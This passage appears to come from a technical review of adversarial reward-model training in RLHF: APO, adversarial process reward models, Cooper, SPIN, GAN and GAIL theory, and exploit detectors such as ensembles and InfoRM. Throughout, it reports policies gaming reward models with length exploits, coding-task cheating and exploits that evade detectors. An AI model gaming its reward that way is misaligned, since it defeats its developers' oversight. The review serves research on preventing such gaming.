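The framework assumes that people write the golden responses, which Cheng and colleagues note is much more expensive than comparing two responses. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote them instead, for 20,000 prompts. The method as tested therefore needs no human labels, but it depends on a stronger model. It also assumes that GPT-4's answer is always better than the policy's, an assumption that becomes less accurate as the policy improves. The golden responses can, however, be reused in every round.

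The policies were two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and a version of it built on Llama 2. The human comparisons came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The table shows how often each 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with about 4,700 held-out human comparisons. Calibration error measures how far their predicted probabilities were from the actual frequencies.

| Reward model's training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
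|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons for 20,000 prompts | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| The same comparisons, trained longer | 63.5% | 0.041 |
| With golden pairs, round 1 | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| With golden pairs, round 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| Round 3, continuing from the previous reward model | 64.2% | 0.093 |
| Golden pairs without human comparisons, round 1 | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Human comparisons for all 86,000 prompts | 72.3% | 0.010 |

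By round 3, the golden pairs had produced about half the gain that came from human comparisons on four times as many prompts. This fraction doesn't measure how much of the loss from policy drift was recovered, because the test pairs are old responses. Of the 4.5-point gain, 3.7 points came in the first round, when the policy's samples still came from the original Alpaca model. The next two rounds added 0.8 points, about the size of the standard error. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from adding GPT-4's answers, before there was any drift to correct.

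Two other results show that training the two models against each other is fragile. Without the human comparisons, the reward model was too inaccurate to train a policy. When each round continued from the previous reward model instead of starting fresh, calibration got worse. The policy trained this way did best of all in the second round, but the third round failed.

### Did the policies improve?

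Cheng and colleagues tried three ways of training the policy: rejection sampling, which fine-tunes it on the highest-scoring of its four responses; RRHF, which trains it to rank responses by reward; and DPO. The next table shows how often the Llama 2 policy beat its starting point after one round. In the first row, most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Policy training | Ordinary reward model | With golden pairs |
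|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| RRHF | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| DPO | 68.9% | 74.2% |

GPT-4 wrote the golden responses and appears to have judged these comparisons too, so the policies may have partly learned its preferences. But human judges also favored the new policies on a sample of 100 prompts, and the DPO policy's average score from a reward model trained on all the human comparisons rose from 1.92 to 2.09.

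Of the three methods, only rejection sampling, the weakest, ran for three rounds. The advantage of updating the reward model over keeping it fixed grew with each round, which is the best evidence that repeated updating helps. RRHF and DPO ran for only one round, so those experiments didn't test how the reward model responds to a policy that has learned to exploit it.

A simpler use of the golden responses is to fine-tune the policy on them directly. The results are mixed on whether the adversarial game uses them better, though the paper concludes that it does. With the original Alpaca, direct fine-tuning scored 1.67, the game with RRHF scored 1.54, and the game with DPO scored 1.92. Ordinary DPO scored 1.84 without any golden responses. A fairer test would be to fine-tune on the golden responses first and then run ordinary DPO.

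### A generator of faulty reasoning

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies a similar game to single steps of a mathematical solution. A generator rewrites a correct step, and the reward model classifies the result as correct or incorrect. The generator is not the policy that developers will eventually use. Unlike in Adv-RM, though, the generator and the reward model take turns training, with five gradient updates per turn.

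The payoffs depend on whether the rewritten step is really correct:

| Rewritten step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's payoff | Reward model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The two payoffs don't always add up to the same number, so this is a general-sum game, whereas Adversarial Preference Optimization is zero-sum.

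The generator's errors became subtler during training. One problem was to find the chance of rolling a 2 after a first roll has changed the numbers on a die. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly calculated the probability for each of the two cases, 2/6 and 1/6, but weighted them equally and got 1/4. The cases have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, respectively, so the right answer is 2/9.

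### What the equilibrium guarantees

Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has at least one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. The proof assumes only that the set of possible outputs is finite and that payoffs vary continuously with the players' probabilities.

A Nash equilibrium can still be useless. Under the payoffs in the table, one occurs when the reward model rejects everything and the generator always writes incorrect steps. The reward model earns the maximum of +1, while the generator earns 0 and could only do worse by writing a correct step. The training procedure avoids this equilibrium by taking half of the reward model's examples from correct steps in the original solutions, but the theorem doesn't cover those examples.

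A second theorem states that training converges to a unique equilibrium at a steady rate. It adds a KL penalty and a bonus for varied outputs to each player's payoff, which makes each payoff strongly concave in that player's own strategy. The proof then treats the whole game as strongly monotone, meaning roughly that the players' combined updates always pull towards one point. That step is not valid for general-sum games. For example, let two players choose numbers a and b, with payoffs

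$$u_1 = -\tfrac12 a^2 + 3ab, \qquad u_2 = -\tfrac12 b^2 + 3ab$$

Each player's payoff is strongly concave in that player's own number, but if both numbers start at 1 and follow their gradients, they grow without limit. In a zero-sum game, the interaction terms would cancel and the argument would work.

According to a footnote in the paper, gradient training may not find the equilibrium, and the researchers don't claim that theirs did. The stabilizing measures still help in practice. Removing the bonus for varied outputs lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and removing the optimizer designed for games lowered it by about 6.

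### How the method decides what is true

A program decides whether a rewritten step is correct by comparing it with the same step in a reference solution. It first uses length, word-level similarity and a sentence embedding to check that the new step is close to the original but not identical. It then looks for mathematical differences, such as expressions that don't simplify to the same result, division by zero or inconsistent units. No person labels the steps, but every training problem needs a complete worked solution. The solutions came from MATH, a public dataset.

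Juneja and colleagues tested the reward model by using it to guide four larger language models as they solved problems. Averaged over five benchmarks, it beat the strongest earlier process reward model, ReST-MCTS, by 2.3 points. (The paper reports 3.4, but several of its averages don't match the individual scores. Its claim that ReST-MCTS does badly with a larger solver also comes from one of these errors.) The gain was largest on OlympiadBench, at 5.2 points. The new reward model was slightly worse on MATH500, which resembles the training problems, so adversarial training seems to help most on unfamiliar problems.

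The researchers also adapted Adv-RM to score individual steps. It averaged 76% and 60% with the two solvers they tried, compared with 83% and 82% for their own method. However, their method used reference solutions to determine correctness, while Adv-RM relied only on disagreement between two reward models.

In a further experiment, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy was trained against the reward model, which was no longer being updated, plus a reward for a correct final answer. The policy reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% using ReST-MCTS and 80.0% using final answers alone. The reward model's reward was the sum of each step's probability of being correct, so a policy could in principle earn more by splitting a solution into more steps. The experiment measured accuracy and didn't test for this exploit.

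The reward model still accepted some flawed proofs, including one that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate and another that used Jensen's inequality outside the range where it holds. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator is too small to produce such mistakes. The checking program may also contribute, because it's hard to write a general rule that detects when a theorem's conditions aren't met, and the generator gets no reward for an error that the program can't confirm.

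### Cooper

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update the reward model alongside the actual policy. The reward model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reads a math problem, its reference answer and a response. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, and the reward model's scores determine how the policy changes.
2. A rule-based program compares the final answers with the reference answer, and the method picks one response that the program accepts.
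3. An assistant language model rewrites this response so that it reaches a wrong answer. The program checks that the answer is now wrong.
4. The reward model learns to prefer the original to the rewritten version.

The program is too strict to be an ideal reward. On a test set, 96% of the responses it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct responses, mostly because it couldn't parse unusual answer formats. The method therefore uses the program to pick correct responses, where it is reliable, and uses the reward model to score everything else. The program is less reliable for step 3, since 28% of the responses it rejected in the same test were correct. A rewrite whose answer is still correct could therefore be counted as wrong if its format is unusual.

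Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated by Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

After about 120 steps, the policy trained against the fixed reward model received almost the maximum reward while its accuracy collapsed. With Cooper, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. For the fixed reward model with Qwen, the paper reports an average of 38.9%, which doesn't match its five scores.

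Updating the reward model clearly prevented the collapse. But using the program's verdict directly as the reward also prevented it, and Cooper beat that simpler method by only half a point. The results don't include repeated training runs, so this difference could be noise.

It's also unclear why the updates work, since the rejected response is always an edited version of a correct one, never the response that fooled the reward model. An exploit enters the reward model's training only if the program mistakenly accepts it, and then it counts as the preferred response. If all 16 responses to a problem are exploits that the program rejects, the method skips the reward model's update for that problem.

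Cooper may avoid the collapse because constant updating changes the reward model's errors before the policy can fully exploit them. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout, which fits this explanation, but the updates could also have repaired the reward model in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. A useful control would make the same kind of pairs from old responses. If the collapse still didn't happen, learning from current outputs would explain little of Cooper's success.

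### Tasks without a verifier

Both mathematical methods need a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a response is correct. Adversarial Preference Optimization doesn't, so it is the only one of the three that could work for open-ended requests such as advice or fiction. Its golden responses are a weaker substitute for a verifier because they show what a good response looks like but don't test the policy's own responses. If GPT-4 and the policy share a flaw, such as inventing sources, the golden pairs contain little evidence against it.

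In their 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues describe training without either safeguard. URPO, which trains a single model as both policy and judge, often failed to develop a reliable judge from its own signals alone and still needed human preference data. They also warn that co-training can settle into an equilibrium where the policy exploits the evaluator in a less visible way. The reward would then look stable, much as it does when training succeeds.

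### What a minimax theory promises

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, study agents that train in a learned simulator and exploit its errors. They point out that a reward model has the same problem, and propose choosing the reward model R̂ that solves

$$\min_{\hat R}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_\pi(R)-V_\pi(\hat R)\big|$$

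Here V_π(R) is the policy's average true reward and V_π(R̂) is its average score from the reward model. A small value would mean that every policy's average score is close to its average true reward, however the policy was trained. None of the three co-training methods guarantees this.

The objective needs an adjustment to work with preference data. Comparisons don't determine whether a constant has been added to every score, but that constant would change the gap. A developer would therefore have to fix the zero point separately, for instance by measuring all scores relative to the SFT model's average.

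For a language model that writes one response per prompt, the theory's main bound reduces to

$$\max_{\pi}\big|V_\pi(R)-V_\pi(\hat R)\big|\;\le\;\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\,|R-\hat R|\,\big]$$

The constant κ is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration makes a response more likely than it is in the training data, so it caps the importance weight of a single response and grows just as quickly with length. If the largest increase is 10% per token, κ reaches 117 after 50 tokens, and an average error of 0.1 points on the old data then permits a gap of almost 12 points. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold if the data don't cover what the policy writes.

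Their solution is to collect new data where the error is largest. They prove that this process converges if both players use no-regret algorithms, which do nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight. After T rounds, the distance from equilibrium is at most the sum of the two players' total regrets divided by T. If each player's total regret is √T, the distance is at most 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. The result applies to the average of the models from all rounds, not to the latest one. It also assumes that the payoff is convex in the model's predictions, which doesn't guarantee that it is convex in a neural network's parameters.

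### The human in the loop

The algorithm needs the true value to find the largest error. In a simulator, the agent can get this value by trying the action in the real environment. For a reward model, Dann and colleagues have a person look at the latest policy's outputs in every round and supply corrections, which are added to the training data. Their theory therefore supports relabeling, similar to what Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, rather than label-free adaptation.

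Their version for reward models also replaces the worst-case policy with one that simply maximizes the current score. These policies can choose different responses. Suppose response A has a score of 6 and a true reward of 5, while B has a score of 4 and a true reward of −3. The worst-case policy writes B, whose score is 7 points too high, while the score-maximizing policy writes A, whose score is only 1 point too high. This substitution avoids using labels on mistakes that the current policy wouldn't exploit, but those mistakes may become worth exploiting after the next update, and the worst-case guarantee no longer applies.

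The experiments cover only simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and measure errors in predicted movement instead of preferences. In the critical regions, where small errors matter most, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. On a pendulum task, it also raised the average error, because a model of limited size had to give up accuracy elsewhere. Limiting the weight of newly found examples also helped. On a simulated hopping robot, the error in the critical regions was 0.077 with a maximum weight of 3, 0.119 with a maximum of 10, and 0.140 with ordinary training.

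For tasks with checkable answers, a verifier could replace the person, as in Cooper, without changing the logic of the method. Using another model's preferences instead would change the guarantee. Even if every assumption held, the reward model would become a robust measure of the other model's judgement, including its mistakes.

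## How far does the comparison with GAN discriminators hold?

The game in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). According to GAN theory, if reference responses always win and the policy's responses always lose, the reward model learns which source a response probably came from, which can be very different from how good the response is.

### GANs and adversarial imitation

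Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks together. The generator turns random noise into an image. The discriminator receives either a real image or a generated one and estimates the probability D that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The two networks play

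$$\min_G\;\max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{real}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_G(x)}$$

An image with probability 0.2 among real images and 0.8 among generated ones gets D = 0.2. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, D is 0.5 for every image, and the discriminator does no better than chance.

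*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) applies the same idea to behavior. GAIL starts from recordings of an expert performing a task, with no reward function. The discriminator learns to tell the policy's actions from the expert's, and the policy gets more reward for actions that look like the expert's. On a simulated humanoid robot, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while plain supervised copying never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

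### The best reward is a ratio of probabilities

A similar result holds for a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Let p(y) be the probability that the reference source writes response y to a given prompt, and π(y) the probability that the policy does. Each training pair contains one response from each source, and the reference response always gets the label "preferred".

Take two possible responses, A and B. The reference source writes A and the policy writes B with probability p(A)π(B). The reverse happens with probability p(B)π(A). Among pairs that contain both, A therefore wins a share of

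$$\frac{p(A)\,\pi(B)}{p(A)\,\pi(B)+p(B)\,\pi(A)}$$

The loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability for A equals this share. Since the prediction is σ(r(A) − r(B)), taking log odds gives

$$r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{p(A)}{\pi(A)}-\log\frac{p(B)}{\pi(B)}$$

A single function satisfies this for every pair at once:

$$r^*(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}+c$$

Suppose the reference source produces answer A with probability 0.2 and the policy produces it with probability 0.8. Leaving out the constant, A's reward is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. The reward depends only on these two probabilities, so it is the same whether A is a brilliant answer or an exploit.

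A real reward model only approximates this result, because it usually has one reference response per prompt to train on and must generalize from features. The ratio then compares how often a feature appears in the golden responses and in the policy's. In the earlier flattery example, 10% of the golden responses flatter the user, compared with 90% of the policy's, so flattering responses score log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, and plain ones score +2.20.

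### Why the policy ends up copying

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the best reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(y)\big]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)+c$$

If the reward model stays up to date while the policy moves in small steps, each step that raises the reward also reduces the KL divergence from the reference distribution. The policy can improve until π = p. The ratio is then 1 for every response and the reward is the constant c, so the reward model can no longer rank responses. This corresponds to a GAN discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere.

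A GAN developer can accept this outcome because the discriminator is only needed to train the generator. Label-free adaptation is meant to produce a better reward model, so reaching the same equilibrium is a failure for that purpose.

It also makes the reference responses a ceiling. In this invented example, the policy has learned to write excellent answers that the reference source rarely manages:

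| Kind of answer | Reference source | Policy | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2% | 20% | −2.30 |
| Ordinary | 88% | 75% | +0.16 |
| Poor | 10% | 5% | +0.69 |

Training on these scores makes excellent answers rarer and poor ones more common. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) describes the same weakness in GAIL, where non-optimal demonstrations lead to a non-optimal policy. The ceiling has little effect until the policy's answers are close to the references in quality.

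### A frozen discriminator is a poor reward

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses almost exactly this adversarial setup. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, provides the reference responses, and the policy is a smaller student model. A discriminator is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to always prefer the teacher's response to the student's.

They also tested a discriminator that stops learning by training one on the outputs of a fixed student, freezing it, and using it as the reward for further training. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With a continually updated discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

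To see how the ratio can produce this result, suppose the student's answers average 300 tokens and the teacher's 350, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. The best reward then rises by 0.02 points per token. A frozen discriminator would score a 1,300-token answer 20 points higher than a 300-token one, although the teacher would almost never write one that long. An updated discriminator stops rewarding length once the student's average reaches 350, and gives shorter answers higher scores if the student overshoots.

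So the updates prevent the exploit without producing a reward model that is safe to reuse. Each version describes how one policy differs from the references. Ho and Ermon call their discriminator a "local cost function", and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that GAIL makes no explicit attempt to recover the expert's reward function. A developer who used the final reward model to choose the best of many samples, or to train another policy, would be relying on whatever small differences remained between the original policy and the references when training stopped.

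The student models improved. GPT-4o gave the 14-billion-parameter student 52.1 points on chat prompts, compared with 50.0 before training and 51.7 for the teacher. The student scored higher than its teacher on all four test sets. This is consistent with the ceiling, which applies to the distribution of responses. A student's average score can exceed its teacher's if it copies the teacher's typical answers and drops the occasional bad ones. The differences between the models' scores are also small. On one test set, the student already scored 50.0 before training, while the teacher scored 49.9.

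### Self-play, where copying is the goal

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPIN, a method that is meant to make a model copy the reference responses in an existing fine-tuning dataset. In each round, the current model answers the dataset's prompts, and a new model learns through a DPO-like loss to prefer the reference responses to those answers. The new model then becomes the current one.

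No separate reward model is necessary, because λ log(π_new/π_old) serves as the reward, where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

This is the best policy for the log-ratio reward under a KL penalty. With λ = 1, the model reaches the reference distribution in one round. With λ = 2 and only two possible responses, a response that makes up 80% of the model's outputs and 20% of the references falls to 50% of outputs after one round and 33% after two, and continues towards 20%.

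Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, make the connection to GAIL explicit. They prove that if λ is at least 1, the KL divergence from the references to the model shrinks each round to at most 1 − 1/λ of its previous value, so λ = 2 at least halves it. They conclude that the references limit what such methods can achieve, however many rounds they run. They also warn that some reference responses are worse than the model's own, which makes the label wrong in those cases.

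In the original SPIN experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two together about 1.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human responses limits how much the model can improve. However, their reference responses came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models rather than written by humans.

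Imitation can still remove a fault that the reference answers don't have. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the starting model invented exact percentages. The reference answer included a disclaimer about having no current data, and after one round the model's answer did too.

Later tests were less favorable to SPIN. Li and colleagues ran three rounds of it on two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, and on a version of Mistral 7B, the model used in the original experiments. They also fine-tuned each model directly on the references. With Qwen3-4B, SPIN averaged 64.8 across their four main benchmarks and direct fine-tuning averaged 64.9. The two methods were within 0.2 points of each other on the other models. SPIN did better on grade-school math, by 0.6 and 2.2 points on the two models tested. Li and colleagues' own variant averaged 66.7 with Qwen3-4B, but in a longer run it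 stopped improving after the third round.

### Keeping human comparisons in the loss

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* adds the loss on the old human comparisons to the loss on golden pairs, which changes the result of the game. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the reference source produces A 20% of the time and B otherwise, while the policy produces A 80% of the time. Suppose people prefer A in 80% of comparisons.

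In golden pairs that contain both responses, A wins only 1 time in 17. Adding an equal number of human comparisons raises its overall share of wins to 43%, so A scores 0.28 points lower than B instead of 2.77. Because A still scores lower, the policy writes it less often, which raises A's share of wins in the golden pairs. When the policy writes A half the time, A wins 20% of the golden pairs and 80% of the human comparisons, so the two responses score the same. The policy's rate of writing A therefore stops at 50% instead of falling to 20%, the rate in the references.

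With three human comparisons for every golden pair, A wins at least 60% of all the comparisons whatever the policy does, and the ceiling disappears for this choice. The weight on the human comparisons therefore determines whether the method imitates the references or follows people's preferences. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* had to give the human comparisons a larger weight to keep the reward model from overfitting the smaller golden set.

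The protection extends only to what the reward model can learn from the old comparisons. If the policy produces a kind of answer that is absent from those comparisons, and the reward model can't generalize to it, the golden pairs alone determine its score. The reward model will then mark the answer down because the references lack it, whether it is an exploit or an improvement. This reasoning suggests that imitation has the most influence on the unfamiliar responses that adaptation is supposed to handle.

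### Rejecting only some of the policy's responses

A filter can protect good answers by keeping them out of the rejected set. If the filter lets a response through as a rejected example with probability f(y), the derivation gives

$$r^*(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)\,f(y)}+c$$

Suppose an excellent answer and an exploit each make up 20% of the policy's responses and 2% of the references. Without a filter, both score −2.30. If the filter rejects 5% of the excellent answers and 80% of the exploits, their scores become +0.69 and −2.08. The difference between these scores comes entirely from the filter, so the reward model learns only as much about quality as the filter already captures. The mathematical methods in the previous section use a verifier as the filter.

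Beigi and colleagues tested this without a verifier. In their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, a filter selects the attacking policy's outputs that look most like exploits, and the exploit detector learns to reject only those. The filter raised the rate at which the detector rated a genuine response above an exploit from 74% to 82%. It also lowered the share of coding tasks on which a policy trained with the detector cheated, from 27.9% to 18.4%. Selecting the rejected examples with the tasks' true metrics instead gave 80% and 19.8%, so the filter did as well as real labels in this setting.

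### Familiar training problems

GANs are hard to train, and similar problems appear in games with reward models. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that each network's loss depends on parameters the other network controls, so training is a game rather than an ordinary optimization problem. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the classical conditions for convergence don't hold when both players are neural networks.

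Early in GAN training, the generator's images are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. When the discriminator's estimated probability that an image is real is D = 0.001, the original objective of minimizing log(1 − D) gives the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore train the generator to maximize log D instead, which makes the gradient with respect to the discriminator's logit about a thousand times as large.

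Chi and colleagues found a similar imbalance. They normally begin with one epoch in which the student copies the teacher's responses and the discriminator learns from the same data. Skipping the student's part lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to the discriminator telling the student's responses from the teacher's too easily. Skipping the discriminator's part instead lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the score from copying alone, so a discriminator that starts too weak also causes problems.

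In SPIN, Li and colleagues saw the size of the gradient fall from about 10⁴ to 10⁻⁴ during training. Nothing bounds a log ratio, so the model can keep widening the gap between references and its own old answers until the loss has almost nothing left to correct. Their variant changes the best reward to

$$r^*(y)=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p(y)-\pi(y)}{p(y)+\pi(y)}$$

where c is now a setting that keeps the reward between −1/c and 1/c. With their choice of c = 2, the response with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 scores −0.3. Gradients stayed between about 10 and 100. The new reward is steadier, but it still depends only on the two probabilities and ignores quality.

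**Collapse to a few outputs.** Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained too long without discriminator updates can map many different noise inputs to the same image. A frozen reward similarly pushes a policy toward the single response with the highest ratio. Even with an up-to-date reward, minimizing D_KL(π‖p) penalizes a policy heavily for writing what the references lack and only lightly for omitting some of what they contain. In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, the student concentrated on the teacher outputs it could reproduce well, while plain copying spread probability over all of them. They consider concentrating an advantage, and it may be for a small student, but it could reduce variety in poems or story ideas.

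SPIN's update rule can make the model cycle. With λ = 0.5, if the model writes a response 80% of the time and the references contain it 20% of the time, the model's rate falls to 1.5% after one round solved exactly and returns to 80% after the next. A smaller λ makes the swings grow. Real rounds stop far short of the exact solution, which probably prevents this, but the formula shows why a stronger penalty (a larger λ) makes training steadier. Li and colleagues' convergence theorem for the general game covers only the average of the models from all rounds, which can converge while the individual models keep cycling.

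A discriminator trained only on the latest outputs can stop recognizing older ones, and the policy can then return to an old exploit. SPIN reduces this risk by training on the model's answers from the two most recent rounds.

### Three stabilizers

Beigi and colleagues use three mechanisms against these problems:

- **Gated updates.** After 200 warm-up steps, the detector learns only while its average confidence that the attacker's recent responses are genuine exceeds 0.5. Otherwise it waits for the attacker to catch up.
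- **A replay buffer.** The detector also trains on up to 1,000 old attacks, chosen because they fooled it. The buffer drops attacks that have become easy to recognize.
- **A slowly moving target network.** The attacker trains against a running average of past detectors, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the current one at each update. An old detector's influence halves after about 138 updates.

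They varied these settings one at a time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Detection is the chance that the detector rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, averaged over three tasks.

| Setting | Detection | Cheating on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 82% | 18.4% |
| No warm-up | 77% | 25.5% |
| Gate opens at 0.4 instead of 0.5 | 78% | 22.8% |
| Buffer of 250 attacks instead of 1,000 | 77% | 25.0% |
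| Target network moves twice as fast | 80% | 21.5% |

Doubling the buffer or slowing the target network further made almost no difference. Even the worst setting in the table left less cheating than the best competing method (32.3%) and ordinary PPO (56.9%), so good tuning accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement. Every run included both a buffer and a target network, so these tests don't show how much the method depends on having either one at all.

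## What signals flag an exploit that nobody has labeled?

Adversarial Reward Auditing, like any method that corrects a reward model with examples of its own mistakes, only works if it can tell exploits from good responses. The reward score alone can't separate them, because both can score equally well. Researchers have tried four other signals: disagreement between reward models, outliers in a reward model's internal representation, a classifier trained on that representation, and a language model that reads the policy's outputs.

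### Disagreement between reward models

The oldest of these signals requires several reward models that differ in their random seed or training data. After scaling every model's scores to the same mean and standard deviation, the ensemble disagreement on a response is

$$U(x,y)=\operatorname{std}\big(R_1(x,y),\dots,R_K(x,y)\big)$$

If two models score a response 1 and −3, U is 2. The method assumes that reward models agree where their training labels determine the answer and disagree where they have to extrapolate.

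Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement indicates poor quality only among adversarial responses. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 on the SFT model's ordinary responses and −0.70 on the adversarial responses from their search policy, so it explained almost none of the variation in gold reward in the first case and about half in the second. They conclude that subtracting disagreement from the reward throughout training may just add noise.

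The search policy's training rewarded disagreement, so its responses are an extreme case. Responses from a policy in ordinary training would probably fall between the two samples. It's also unclear what the correlations measure. Just before reporting them, the paper redefines U as R₁ − λR₂, the search reward described earlier. If the correlations use that definition, the −0.70 mainly shows that very low scores from the second model are informative.

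Disagreement among reward models can't reveal the errors they share, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues documented in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Their ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because every member made a similar mistake on some exploits. Ensembles built from separately pretrained language models did better than those built from a single pretrained model, but their members still had errors in common. A newer experiment by Beigi and colleagues fits this pattern. Averaging several reward models lowered the rate of cheating on coding tasks from 56.9% to 40.6%, while the SFT model cheated on 3.8%.

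### Outliers in a compressed representation

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* looks for exploits with a single reward model, called InfoRM. Its transformer compresses each response into a short list of numbers, the latent representation S, and a small network turns S into a score. With X as the pair of responses and Y as the human choice between them, training aims to maximize

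$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y)$$

The first term rewards information about the human choice, and the second penalizes all other information about the responses. Unlike the multi-view loss of Lang and colleagues, this objective encourages the model to keep differences in quality.

In practice, InfoRM minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss plus a cost for each response:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\,|\,x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

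Here g is the scoring network, and the KL term pulls every representation toward the same standard normal distribution. Suppose the model encodes some feature as +1 in the chosen response and −1 in the rejected one, with a standard deviation of 1. The KL term is then 0.5 for each response, so with β = 0.1 the pair adds 0.1 to the loss. Encoding the feature this strongly reduces the total loss only if it lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by more than 0.1. A preference for length can remain if it helps predict the labels, although policies trained with InfoRM did write shorter responses than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

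To detect exploits, the method compares each of the policy's responses with the SFT model's. With μ and Σ as the mean and covariance of the SFT responses' representations, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

This measures distance relative to normal variation. A shift of 2 units counts as 4 standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5 units, but as 1 where it is 2 units.

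If the SFT representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as S has dimensions. With 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 for SFT responses and exceeds about 168 for 1% of them. The method flags responses beyond that cutoff and uses the flagged share to measure how badly the policy is exploiting the reward model. The researchers discard the most unusual SFT responses before estimating Σ, so the test probably flags slightly more than 1% of ordinary responses.

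The tests used four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 identified exploits by their severe repetition, excessive caution or drift off topic. In InfoRM's representation, these exploits were consistently far from the SFT responses, while the policy's other responses stayed close. When a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of its responses flagged as exploits rose sharply late in training, as its win rate fell. Stopping training when this share rose gave a better policy than adding a KL penalty.

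The evidence for detection is mostly visual. The plots show clear separation, but they don't include a false-alarm rate to compare with other detectors. The compression also appears essential, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to exploits.

The distance can also serve as a penalty during training. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained with this penalty beat ones trained with a KL penalty on 51% to 62% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 13% to 17%. The lead was much smaller on harmlessness prompts, where they won on 30% to 33% and lost on 24% to 28%.

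### What unusual responses can and can't show

The researchers justify the distance penalty with a worst-case argument. Suppose the score is a weighted sum θᵀs, and the human labels determine the weights only to within a region around the estimate θ̂. The lowest score that any weights in this region give to a response is

$$\hat\theta^\top s-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}$$

where B sets the size of the region. The subtracted term is the Mahalanobis distance when the average representation is zero, so the penalty charges a response for how uncertain its score is.

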